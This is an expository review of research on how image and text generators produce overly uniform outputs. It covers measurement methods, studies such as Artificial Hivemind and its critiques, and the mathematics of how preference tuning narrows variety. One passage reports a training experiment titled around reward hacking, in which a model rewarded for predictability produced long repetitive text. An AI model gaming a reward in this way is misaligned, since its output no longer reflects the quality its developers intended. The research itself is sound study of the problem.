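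A difference in measurement is a better explanation. Landmarks record the shape of a face but not its skin, hair, lighting or background. A face could have very average proportions and still stand out because its skin is too smooth. In the study by Ivory and colleagues, participants who relied more on smoothness were better at spotting generated faces. The instructions may also have affected the ratings. Both studies asked the same question about standing out, but Miller and colleagues asked people who did not know that some faces were artificial, while Ivory and colleagues asked immediately after participants had decided whether a face was real.

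Ethnicity matters more to whether people think a face is real, but it does not explain why StyleGAN2's faces passed as human and Firefly's often did not. If a quarter of the faces were White, the StyleGAN2 results would imply that people judge 55% of generated faces and 52% of real ones to be human. For Firefly, the figures were 43% and 74%. The generator probably accounts for much of this difference, although Ivory and colleagues also gave participants labelled examples and practice first. GAN faces also vary in how often they fool people. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3, a newer version, and untrained control participants identified only about 30% of its faces as artificial.

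Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking people who don't know that any of the faces are artificial to rate how much each of the 1,200 faces stands out. They would then compare the ratings with the landmark distances for each generator and ethnic group.

### Pictures in general

Pictures of a city or of success have no obvious average, so researchers usually look for repetition. In one method, an image generator makes a picture, a second model captions it, and the generator makes a new picture from the caption. This cycle repeats many times. Hintze and colleagues found that such loops ended in about a dozen styles.

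*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) measured how quickly a similar loop settles. From the second round onward, the similarity between consecutive images was generally above 0.75, where 1 means identical. But a loop can settle without drifting toward a common prototype, since each starting picture might lead to a different stable one. Hintze and colleagues' finding that many loops reached the same few styles is more informative about such drift.

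Loops also magnify small effects. If each round kept 90% of whatever made a picture unusual, 12% would remain after 20 rounds and 0.5% after 50. Most users ask for one picture and would see only the first 10% loss. The captions may cause part of that loss, since the generator cannot restore a detail that the caption leaves out. Loops therefore show the direction of a drift better than they show its size in ordinary use.

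In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) wrote two prompts for each of 70 values, such as success, pleasure and honesty. For success, the prompts were "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Each of four image generators made 50 pictures per prompt, for a total of 28,000. Another model described the people, clothes, objects, setting and action in each picture, and software grouped the descriptions into 121 recurring scenes and 56 broader situations.

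A man in a suit at an office desk appeared in 62.8% of the pictures of success. The pictures of pleasure mostly showed women on beaches, in silk robes or with cocktails. Across the positive values, 89% of pictures showed one person alone, and children almost never appeared on their own. The prompts asked for "a person", which could have encouraged solitary figures, but when the researchers asked for "an image representing" each value instead, 78% of the pictures still showed one person alone.

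The researchers summarise variety with an effective number, which is how many equally common situations would produce repeats at the observed rate. It averaged 3.46 for the models and was 15.20 for people, based on an earlier survey in which participants from several countries listed situations where each value matters. People associated success with athletic training, exams and career advancement, while the models mostly showed office work.

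The models' small samples explain little of this gap. A model with exactly the variety of the human answers would still have an effective number of about 12 in a sample of 50 pictures. The difference between the tasks is more important, because the survey asked when a value matters, while the models had to depict a person who has it. Someone who lists an exam as a situation where success matters might still draw an executive when asked for a successful person. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues call the comparison an approximation. A fairer comparison would ask people to describe the picture they would make for the same prompt.

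Guidance alone does not explain the narrow results. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced the most varied pictures even though it used guidance. Its effective number of situations was 5.34, compared with 2.66 to 3.13 for the three less varied models. One of those three, FLUX.2, ran without explicit guidance. Training data and tuning may matter more, including tuning with reward models that give ugly images lower scores.

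When the prompt described them, the generators could produce scenes that they left out by default. For the 20 values with the least variety, the researchers added descriptions of underrepresented scenes to the prompts, such as a group of people of different ages celebrating at home. FLUX.2's effective number of scenes rose from 3.3 to 18.7, with almost no change in an automatic score for visual appeal. Part of the increase comes from the method itself, because 40 of the 50 pictures for each value were made from 20 different descriptions.

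### Designing an image test

A sound test starts with real images from a named population. To test whether a model's portraits of nurses are too typical, the tester could collect random photographs of nurses in one country and compute an average for each group in the comparison. The tester should not choose photographs to match the generated ones, because matching can hide a difference between the model and the population. The tester should also keep generated pictures with visible flaws, or report the results with and without them.

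The results should include the sampling settings, which are ψ for a GAN and the guidance strength, number of steps and exact model version for a diffusion model. Some software reports 1 + g instead of g, so a guidance setting of 7.5 can mean g = 6.5. Where the model allows it, running the same prompts without truncation or guidance shows how much of the narrowing comes from sampling. Commercial services often hide these settings. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues could not see them for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so their results for that model describe the whole service.

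The test needs human ratings as well as geometric distances, since the two produced different results for Firefly's faces. The raters should not know that any pictures are artificial, and should rate how much each one stands out before being asked whether it is real. The number of pictures matters as much as the number of raters. With the standard deviation of half a point assumed above, a tester would need about 120 real and 120 generated faces for a gap of 0.13 points to be twice its standard error.

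## Testing whether a model's texts are too alike

Texts have no landmarks that software can locate, as faces do, so researchers measure how alike they are by either using a model to turn each text into numbers or sorting the texts by what they say. The two methods can give different results for the same texts, and much of the debate over whether language models write too uniformly is about how far to trust the numbers.

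### Measuring similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Fifty answers to one prompt make 1,225 pairs, and researchers usually report the average over all of them. If every embedding has length 1, one minus this average is almost exactly the variance of the embeddings around their centre. Average similarity therefore measures spread, not how many different ideas the answers contain. Clustering algorithms group embeddings that lie close together, but the number of groups depends heavily on the algorithm and its settings.

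Embedding similarity also matches readers' judgments imperfectly. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar 90 pairs of model answers were, including in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. The ratings for form depended on features such as lists and length, which embeddings mostly miss. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

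### Counting ideas

The alternative is to label each answer with the idea it expresses and count the labels. If idea i has a share p_i of the answers, the Shannon entropy H and the effective number of ideas are

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

effective number = e^H

The effective number is how many equally common ideas would have the same entropy. Suppose 80% of answers express one idea and two other ideas have 10% each. Then H = 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.64. The effective number is about 1.9, so the answers are about as varied as if they were split evenly between two ideas.

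A model that produces two ideas with shares of 66 and 34% has the same effective number, 1.9, as the 80/10/10 model, so researchers should report the shares as well. Someone who wants a third idea can eventually get it from the 80/10/10 model but never from the 66/34 model. The effective number also depends on the formula. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues calculated their effective number of pictured situations from how often two pictures match, which gives common ideas more weight. Their formula gives 80/10/10 an effective number of 1.5 instead of 1.9.

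A model could raise its effective number by writing nonsense. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by counting only valid answers and dividing the effective number by how many valid answers exist. The paper also reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso, in Chile, when asked for a random city, so its output was narrow even though few people would think of that city first.

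Some features, such as characters' first names, can be measured without labels. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calculates the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a first name. Without any countermeasures, this chance averaged 7.3% across 20 models, about what it would be if a model used 14 names equally often.

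### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to GPT-4 and selected 100 to test how similar models' answers are. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers averaged the similarity between its answers to the same query. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and 0.9 in 44%. Answers paired at random from the whole collection, mostly to different queries, had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

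Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising". Two models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word, although both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and may have shared training data. The 50 most similar answers to each query came from about eight different models on average.

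Their main example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They plotted 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one of answers comparing time to a river and a smaller one of answers comparing it to a weaver.

The sampling method may have hidden some variety. Jiang and colleagues set a parameter called top-p to 0.9, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% and discards the rest. An answer that must start with a discarded token cannot appear, so the setting removes some rare answers much as truncation removes unusual faces. They also tried min-p, a method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2. The share above 0.8 was still 61.2%.

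### River, weaver and the long tail

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the time prompt with 15 mostly newer models and collected 750 answers. They also analysed 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, shared by Jiang and colleagues. A two-dimensional map of the original answers shows less than a fifth of the variance, so groups that overlap on the map can be far apart in other dimensions.

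Three clustering algorithms found 42, 5 and 4 clusters in the original answers. But when Schaeffer and colleagues took samples of 750 of these answers, two of the three algorithms found three clusters or fewer. Counts this unstable are weak evidence for or against there being two clusters.

The labels are more informative. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, read nearly all the answers and recorded everything each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones, and the weaver in 13.6% and 3.3%. There were also many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle.

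Most of this tail came from a few models that offered several metaphors to choose from. In the new set, 132 answers did this, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those answers. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 overall but only 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, where the river's share was 85%. A user with unusual taste therefore has a much better chance of getting a suitable metaphor from a model that offers several, and average similarity would not reveal this difference.

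Time was also a favourable example for the Hivemind claim. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics before collecting any answers and used the same language model to label the main idea of 100 answers on each. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same query with answers to unrelated queries. Two descriptions of phone cases will always be more alike than a description of a phone case and a plan for a religion, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. They identified the ideas by clustering for 50 prompts and by labels for 15. The median similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labels, and 32% and 20% of the pairs, respectively,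 exceeded 0.8. Two answers can therefore score above 0.8 even if their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief.

Average similarity also responds weakly to the number of ideas. If pairs with the same idea had a similarity of 0.85 and pairs with different ideas 0.70, the averages would be:

| Shares of ideas | Effective number | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
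| One idea | 1 | 0.85 |
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| Three equal shares | 3 | 0.75 |
| Ten equal shares | 10 | 0.72 |

On these assumptions, going from three ideas to ten lowers the average similarity by only 0.03. Real similarities vary around such values, which makes them even harder to interpret. In the labelled answers, a pair with the same idea was more similar than a pair with different ideas only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

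The similarities between models look less striking against this baseline, since the lowest, 0.71, is about what different ideas alone would produce. The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to interpret, because it falls between the 1 we would see if every model wrote in its own way and the 22 or so we would see if nobody could tell the models apart.

Some of the original effect survives. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas (61.2% in the min-p test, against 32% and 20%). The true ratio may be larger. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% in their text as a share of response pairs, but the caption of the matching figure describes averages for each prompt. If the caption is right, the 61.2% should be compared with the share of prompts whose different-idea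 pairs averaged above 0.8. That share was 11 of 50 prompts by clustering and 1 of 15 by labels, so the original share would be about three or nine times as high. The second ratio rests on a single prompt, but both suggest that the models often repeated ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the description of two clusters, though not the finding that the models favoured the river. They also dispute the conclusion that only changes to training can restore variety, since different prompts also raised their measures of variety. They note that people have compared time to a river since the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same prompt, it is unclear whether the models' preference for rivers is a collapse or an accurate reflection of how people write.

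The Hivemind paper's limitations section is more cautious than the passages the critics quote. In it, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple, that embeddings may miss some creative variation, and that they have not established what causes the sameness.

### Whether different models are converging

Qiu and colleagues tested 18 models on 279 prompts and put each of 25 measures on a common scale:

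N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

D_within is the average distance between one model's answers to the same prompt, D_between is the distance between answers from different models, and D_random is the distance between answers paired at random across all prompts. N is 1 if answers from two models differ no more than answers from one model do. It was 0.91 for embeddings but only 0.34 for BLEU, which measures shared wording, so the models' answers were similar in meaning but worded differently.

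The value of 0.91 makes the models look more alike than they were. The distance was 0.895 between random answers to unrelated prompts, 0.176 between answers from different models, and 0.101 between answers from the same model. Answers from different models were therefore 74% farther apart than answers from the same one, but both distances look small beside 0.895.

Among the measures that changed significantly between 2024 and 2026, 17 of 22 showed each model's own answers becoming more alike, while 14 of 21 showed answers from different models becoming less alike. If this continues, people who use the same model will get increasingly similar answers, and switching to another model will add more variety than it used to.

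### Comparing models with people

Several studies have collected the human answers that the Hivemind study lacked. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people and models how drone operators should handle personal data. The average similarity was 0.347 among human answers and 0.535 among the models'. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose a ratio for such comparisons, which for embeddings reduces to

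ρ = (1 − average model similarity) / (1 − average human similarity)

For the drone question, ρ is 0.465 / 0.653 = 0.71, so the models' answers had about 71% of the variety of people's. But a typical model answer was more than twice as long as a typical human answer and mentioned four themes rather than one. Answers that all cover the same four themes will resemble one another even though each contains more ideas. The models' emphasis also differed. About 30% of people wanted the operators to delete their data, but only 11% of the models' answers mentioned this.

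Azad and Baten applied the ratio to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the models' texts with 87 people's short stories, 3,047 ideas for using everyday objects and 659 advertising slogans. All three models had a ratio below 1 on all three tasks. The results held when the researchers compared plot summaries of the stories, grouped the ideas by underlying concept and looked for repeated phrasing in the slogans. These checks make the finding more convincing than embeddings alone would.

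Most other comparisons have similar results. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers to standard creativity tests much more alike than people's, even after allowing for the structure of the answers. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people's first ideas were also more spread out than models'. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models' answers were less varied than people's overall, but somewhat more varied for a few feelings, including self-esteem.

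### Comparing models with their training data

A model's output can also be compared with its training data. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) defines generative monoculture as a narrower spread of some attribute in a model's output than in the human-written data it learned from. The attribute could be the opinion in a book review or the algorithm in a program. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers used public collections that the models had probably learned from.

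For each of 742 books, the researchers compared ten reviews from the website Goodreads with up to ten generated ones. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative, and the researchers counted the books whose reviews were more than 95% positive. Because each set had at most ten reviews, a book counted only if every review in the set was positive.

| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
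|---|---|
| Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, fine-tuned on conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama 2, tuned on human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

The tuned models moved toward favourable reviews rather than toward the average human review, which would have been mixed for many of these books. People who disliked a book would find nothing like their own opinion. The size of the gap depends partly on the prompt. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to write as particular people, the 82.1% fell to 58.1%. They also discarded incoherent generated reviews and may have removed some unusual ones in doing so.

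In programming, less varied output can be better. The models' solutions to 100 problems were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human solution, and they generally ran faster. But even among correct solutions, the models used a smaller range of algorithms. Wu and colleagues warn that many companies could end up with the same security flaws if their engineers all rely on such code.

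### Comparing models with the past

*Cultural Collapse* (Heuser, 2025) compared 15,018 poems from nine models with four centuries of published verse. When a prompt did not mention rhyme, 95% of the models' poems rhymed (93 to 99% for individual models). When told not to rhyme, the models still rhymed 53% of the time. In the published verse, 84 to 91% of poems by poets born before the late nineteenth century rhymed, but the share then fell, reaching 4% for postwar poets.

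The training data do not seem to explain how often the models rhyme. Heuser searched one model's public training data for known poems and tested whether other models had memorised them. The poems the models had probably seen rhymed about as often as the rest. Tuning greatly increased rhyming. When completing poems by postwar poets, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 rhymed about 60% of the time, compared with about 10% for the base version.

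Whether the models' poems are too alike depends on which human poems they are compared with. A collection in which 95% of poems rhyme has an effective number of 1.2 on this feature, and so does one in which 4% do. By this measure the models are no more uniform than postwar poets, although most of the models' poems rhyme and few of the poets' do. Heuser also cites a study by Walsh, Preus and Gronski in which about 90% of the models' poems rhymed, compared with 65% of human poems. The human poems in that study have an effective number of 1.9, so the models do look narrow in comparison.

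Neither collection shows what ordinary people would write if asked for a poem. Published postwar poets tended to avoid rhyme, while people who write verses for birthdays and weddings often use it. Perhaps most users who ask for a poem want it to rhyme, in which case the default serves them well. The 53% is stronger evidence of a fault because those prompts explicitly asked for something else.

A model can also move away from the historical majority. When Heuser asked models to recall which authors Random House had published in particular years between 1950 and 2000, about half of those they listed were white, while the true share was 90 to 95%.

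### A better test

Investigators should choose prompts on many topics before they see any answers. If they picked a single topic afterwards, they could make models look uniform by choosing metaphors about time, or varied by choosing metaphors about nature.

Investigators also need people to answer the same prompts, with the same instructions and at a similar length. Each human answer should come from a different person, because a model's users are different people, and one person who answered 50 times would probably repeat ideas too. They must also make sure that people write the answers themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline. Supervised writing sessions or answers from before chatbots became common would avoid this problem.

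The next step is to label the ideas as well as measure distances. Labellers should use one set of labels for all the answers, without knowing which came from people. If a model does the labelling, people should check a sample, because finer labels increase the number of ideas counted and nothing in the texts determines how fine the labels should be.

Finally, the investigators should report how often the model gave each idea that only a few people gave. Averages can hide the loss of these ideas. Suppose that one idea has a share of 90% and ten others have 1% each. With the similarities assumed in the table above, a model that dropped all ten would raise the average similarity only from 0.82 to 0.85. Fifty answers per prompt are too few to measure how often rare ideas appear. An idea with a true share of 1% has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 answers, and raising that chance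 to 95% requires 299 answers.

Azad and Baten come closest to this procedure, using matched human answers and comparing both distances and concepts. However, their main ratio averages over pairs, so it is a poor measure of rare ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed their topics in advance, labelled the ideas and described the tail, but had no usable human answers. It is unclear whether any published study combines prompts chosen in advance, matched human answers, labelled ideas and a full account of the tail.

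## How preference tuning favours typical answers and majority tastes

The tuned versions of Llama wrote more favourable book reviews and more rhyming poems than the base versions. Preference tuning could cause such changes if raters favour familiar text, if training exaggerates a modest preference, or if a reward model merges the tastes of people who disagree. Each of these mechanisms follows from the objective that developers maximise, so the analysis starts with the model that would score highest on it.

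### The model that preference tuning aims for

For a single prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, is then

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the maximum, using a constant λ to enforce that constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

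r(y) − β (log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into a constant Z, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The ideal tuned model therefore starts from the old probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z cancels in a comparison of two answers:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

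If answer a's reward is one point higher than answer b's, the odds of a over b rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If their rewards are equal, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever β is. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out both properties in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and conclude that the objective itself leads to the loss of variety, even when training works correctly.

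*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that an answer the starting model could give never falls to a probability of exactly zero, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion holds only if "collapse" means a probability of zero. An answer that appears once in 5,000 replies still has a positive probability, but hardly any user will see it.

Most reward models turn raters' comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers a to b depends on the difference between their rewards:

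P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If 70% of raters choose a, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters reward text partly for being familiar. They cite older psychological findings that people come to like what they see often, and that they judge text that is easy to read to be truer and better. They write the reward as

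r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is how useful the answer really is, α is the strength of the bias, and the log-probability under a base model stands in for familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model gives three equally useful one-word answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives about 66, 24 and 11%. If α is four times β, then γ is 5 and the probabilities become about 92, 7 and 1%. For one-word answers, this is the same as lowering the sampling temperature to 1/γ. A better reward model would not prevent this, because it would learn the raters' bias more accurately.

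To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a regression to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was more typical than the other in its pair by one standard deviation of such gaps had about a 59% chance of the higher helpfulness rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

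They also tested five smaller base models on four other preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so raters may have preferred those answers because they were better. In one dataset, GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so that result is not evidence about human raters.

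### How far the typicality model holds

The fitted α has to be rescaled before it goes into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. In an answer of 200 tokens, the average is the total divided by 200, so a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only about 0.003 on the total. With β = 0.1, this gives γ = 1.03, which leaves 50/30/20 almost unchanged. Without the rescaling, α = 0.57 would give γ = 6.7 and turn 50/30/20 into 97/3/0.

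The bias is still not negligible for long answers, because their total probabilities differ by enormous factors. According to the regression, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival gains about 0.35 in reward, which multiplies its odds by 33 at β = 0.1. The HelpSteer result doesn't provide an exponent for one-word answers like those in the example, because nobody fitted α on such answers.

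The power γ also applies to each exact wording rather than to each idea. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and to a thief in 40%, spread evenly over ten. Each river wording has a probability of 0.6%, and each thief wording has a probability of 4%. With γ = 2, the thief comparison's share rises to 82%. Typicality bias therefore favours the most predictable sentence, and it favours the most common idea only if that idea's wordings are also predictable.

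The derivation also assumes that π_ref is the same model in the reward and the KL penalty. In the reward, π_ref represents what raters find familiar, so a base model is a sensible choice. In the KL penalty, π_ref is the model that tuning starts from, which has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. If the two models differ, the result is π_start · π_base^(α/β) instead of a single model raised to a power. This result still favours familiar text, but the sharpening no longer follows from γ alone.

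The most serious doubt is whether the regression measured familiarity at all. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organised or more coherent, and these qualities may also make text more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, show how hard it is to separate quality from predictability. They tried to make Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, write pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking for an improbable story had no clear effect on predictability. Raising the temperature to 1.3 made stories less predictable, but one of the four high-temperature stories that the researchers read blind contradicted itself about whether a river existed. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable ones had breaks in their logic. Across both methods,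 the researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. Eight pairs and two readers are too few to establish a general rule, but the result gives reason to expect that some of the apparent bias in HelpSteer is a reasonable preference for coherent text.

In the same study, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes models favour predictable writing when they act as judges. They gave 200 pairs of stories to each judge, a base or tuned version of Zephyr or OLMo-2, and measured its probability of choosing each story as the better one. The tuned models' own stories were more predictable than the base models'. By the best estimate, though, tuning did not raise any judge's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the data cannot rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The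 judges were small language models answering a question, so the result applies only indirectly to reward models and not to human raters. It does suggest that tuning can make a model write more predictably without making it favour predictable text as a judge.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested the effect of typicality more directly by rewarding it while training a model to follow checkable instructions, such as a required format. Answers that passed the check received a bonus that rose with their average log-probability per token under a reference model. That average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so the typical probability of a token went from about 22% to 51%. Response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition. Strongly rewarding predictability thus pushes a model beyond stock answers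 into repetitive text, which real assistants seldom produce. If typicality bias affects them, it must be weak enough for the KL penalty or other parts of the reward to limit it.

### Preference collapse

Variety can also disappear when raters have no bias and the reward model is exact. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) first considers training without a KL penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, that answer has a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximises the average reward always gives it. Adding the penalty makes this less extreme, but the result then depends on the penalty's weight, β, and on the starting model.

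Take two answers, and suppose that 70% of people prefer the first. With an exact reward, the optimum gives the first answer odds of

[π_ref(1) / π_ref(2)] · (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

If the starting model is evenly split and β is 1, the tuned model gives the majority's answer in 70% of replies, as Xiao and colleagues think it should. If the starting model is split 60/40 in favour of the majority's answer and β is still 1, the odds of that answer are 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1, and its share is 78%. If the starting model is evenly split but β is 0.1, the odds are 2.33 to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1, and the majority's answer appears in 99.98% of replies. A user would have to ask about 3,300 times for an even chance of seeing the other answer. The table gives the majority's share for these and other settings.

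| Starting share of the majority's answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 70% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 60% | 78% | 89% | 99.99% |

With a starting share of 30% and β = 0.5, the result is correct only because two errors cancel. A developer could choose a β that gives 70% for any one prompt (about 1.9 for the 60/40 start), but the same β has to be used for all prompts, and their starting shares differ. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with other common measures of distance from the starting model does not remove the problem.

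They call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the starting model gives one answer a probability close to 0 or 100% and tuning preserves the imbalance. As evidence that this occurs, they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two language models from Meta. The starting model's probabilities within a pair were usually close to 0 and 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

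This evidence is weaker than it looks because the imbalance may come from differences in answer length, as Xiao and colleagues suspect. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a 100-token answer is about 22,000 times as probable as a 110-token one, even if both express the same opinion. To show that tuning loses a minority's view, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the answers that express it.

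*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure to concentrate comes from maximising the expected reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. The two accounts are mathematically compatible. The reward term makes a 70/30 split more extreme as β falls, and the penalty pulls the result toward a starting model that may itself be lopsided, so a developer who wants 70/30 has to deal with both.

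Whether a β of 0.1 is small depends on the scale of the rewards. The β that recovers the true proportions is 10 if the reward model exaggerates every difference tenfold, and 0.1 if it shrinks them tenfold. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards are often inaccurate and that β may then act as a useful correction. So a published β does not by itself show that a model has collapsed.

A 70/30 split among comparisons does not always mean that 30% of people have a different taste. The same split could arise if everybody slightly preferred the first answer and each person chose it 70% of the time. In that case, a model that always gave the first answer would match everyone's preference. Asking the same raters twice, as Hönekopp did with faces, would distinguish the two cases, because people with settled tastes would repeat their choices.

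### When training misses the optimum

The formula describes the best of all possible distributions, which a real model may be unable to represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this with toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. The reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. According to the formula, valid outputs should keep their original proportions however small β is, because their rewards are equal. In training runs from eight random starting models, nearly all outputs became valid, but their variety collapsed. Other models of the same type came much closer to the ideal proportions, although the one that came closest by one measure produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. When the penalty is weak, a limited model that cannot produce outputs that are both valid and varied loses the variety.

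Real language models are far more flexible than these, but they too may narrow more than the formula predicts. Stopping training early can instead leave a model closer to its starting point. Xiao and colleagues note that this reduces the bias without removing it, because training still moves the model toward the same distribution.

A larger β preserves variety in some conditions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) varied β from 0.001 to 0.3 in a small model whose rewards came from automatic checks instead of people. On a task called PantryPlan, the model trained with β = 0.3 had a diversity score of 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and solved 83% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same β gave a diversity score of only 0.10 and a success rate of 21%, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed earlier correct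 solutions. The penalty can only preserve variety that the starting model has, and it may also stop the model from learning what it needs to.

### Aggregating people who disagree

So far the reward has represented one population with one set of preferences. Suppose instead that 60% of people would score answer A at 10 out of 10 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% would score A at 0 and B at 10. Both groups would score answer C, a compromise, at 7.

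| Answer | Score from the 60% | Score from the 40% | Mean score | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

A reward model that learned from the scores would rank C first. Most reward models learn from comparisons instead, where A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and C beats B by the same margin. The comparisons therefore favour A, the majority's answer, even though its score is 0 for 40% of people.

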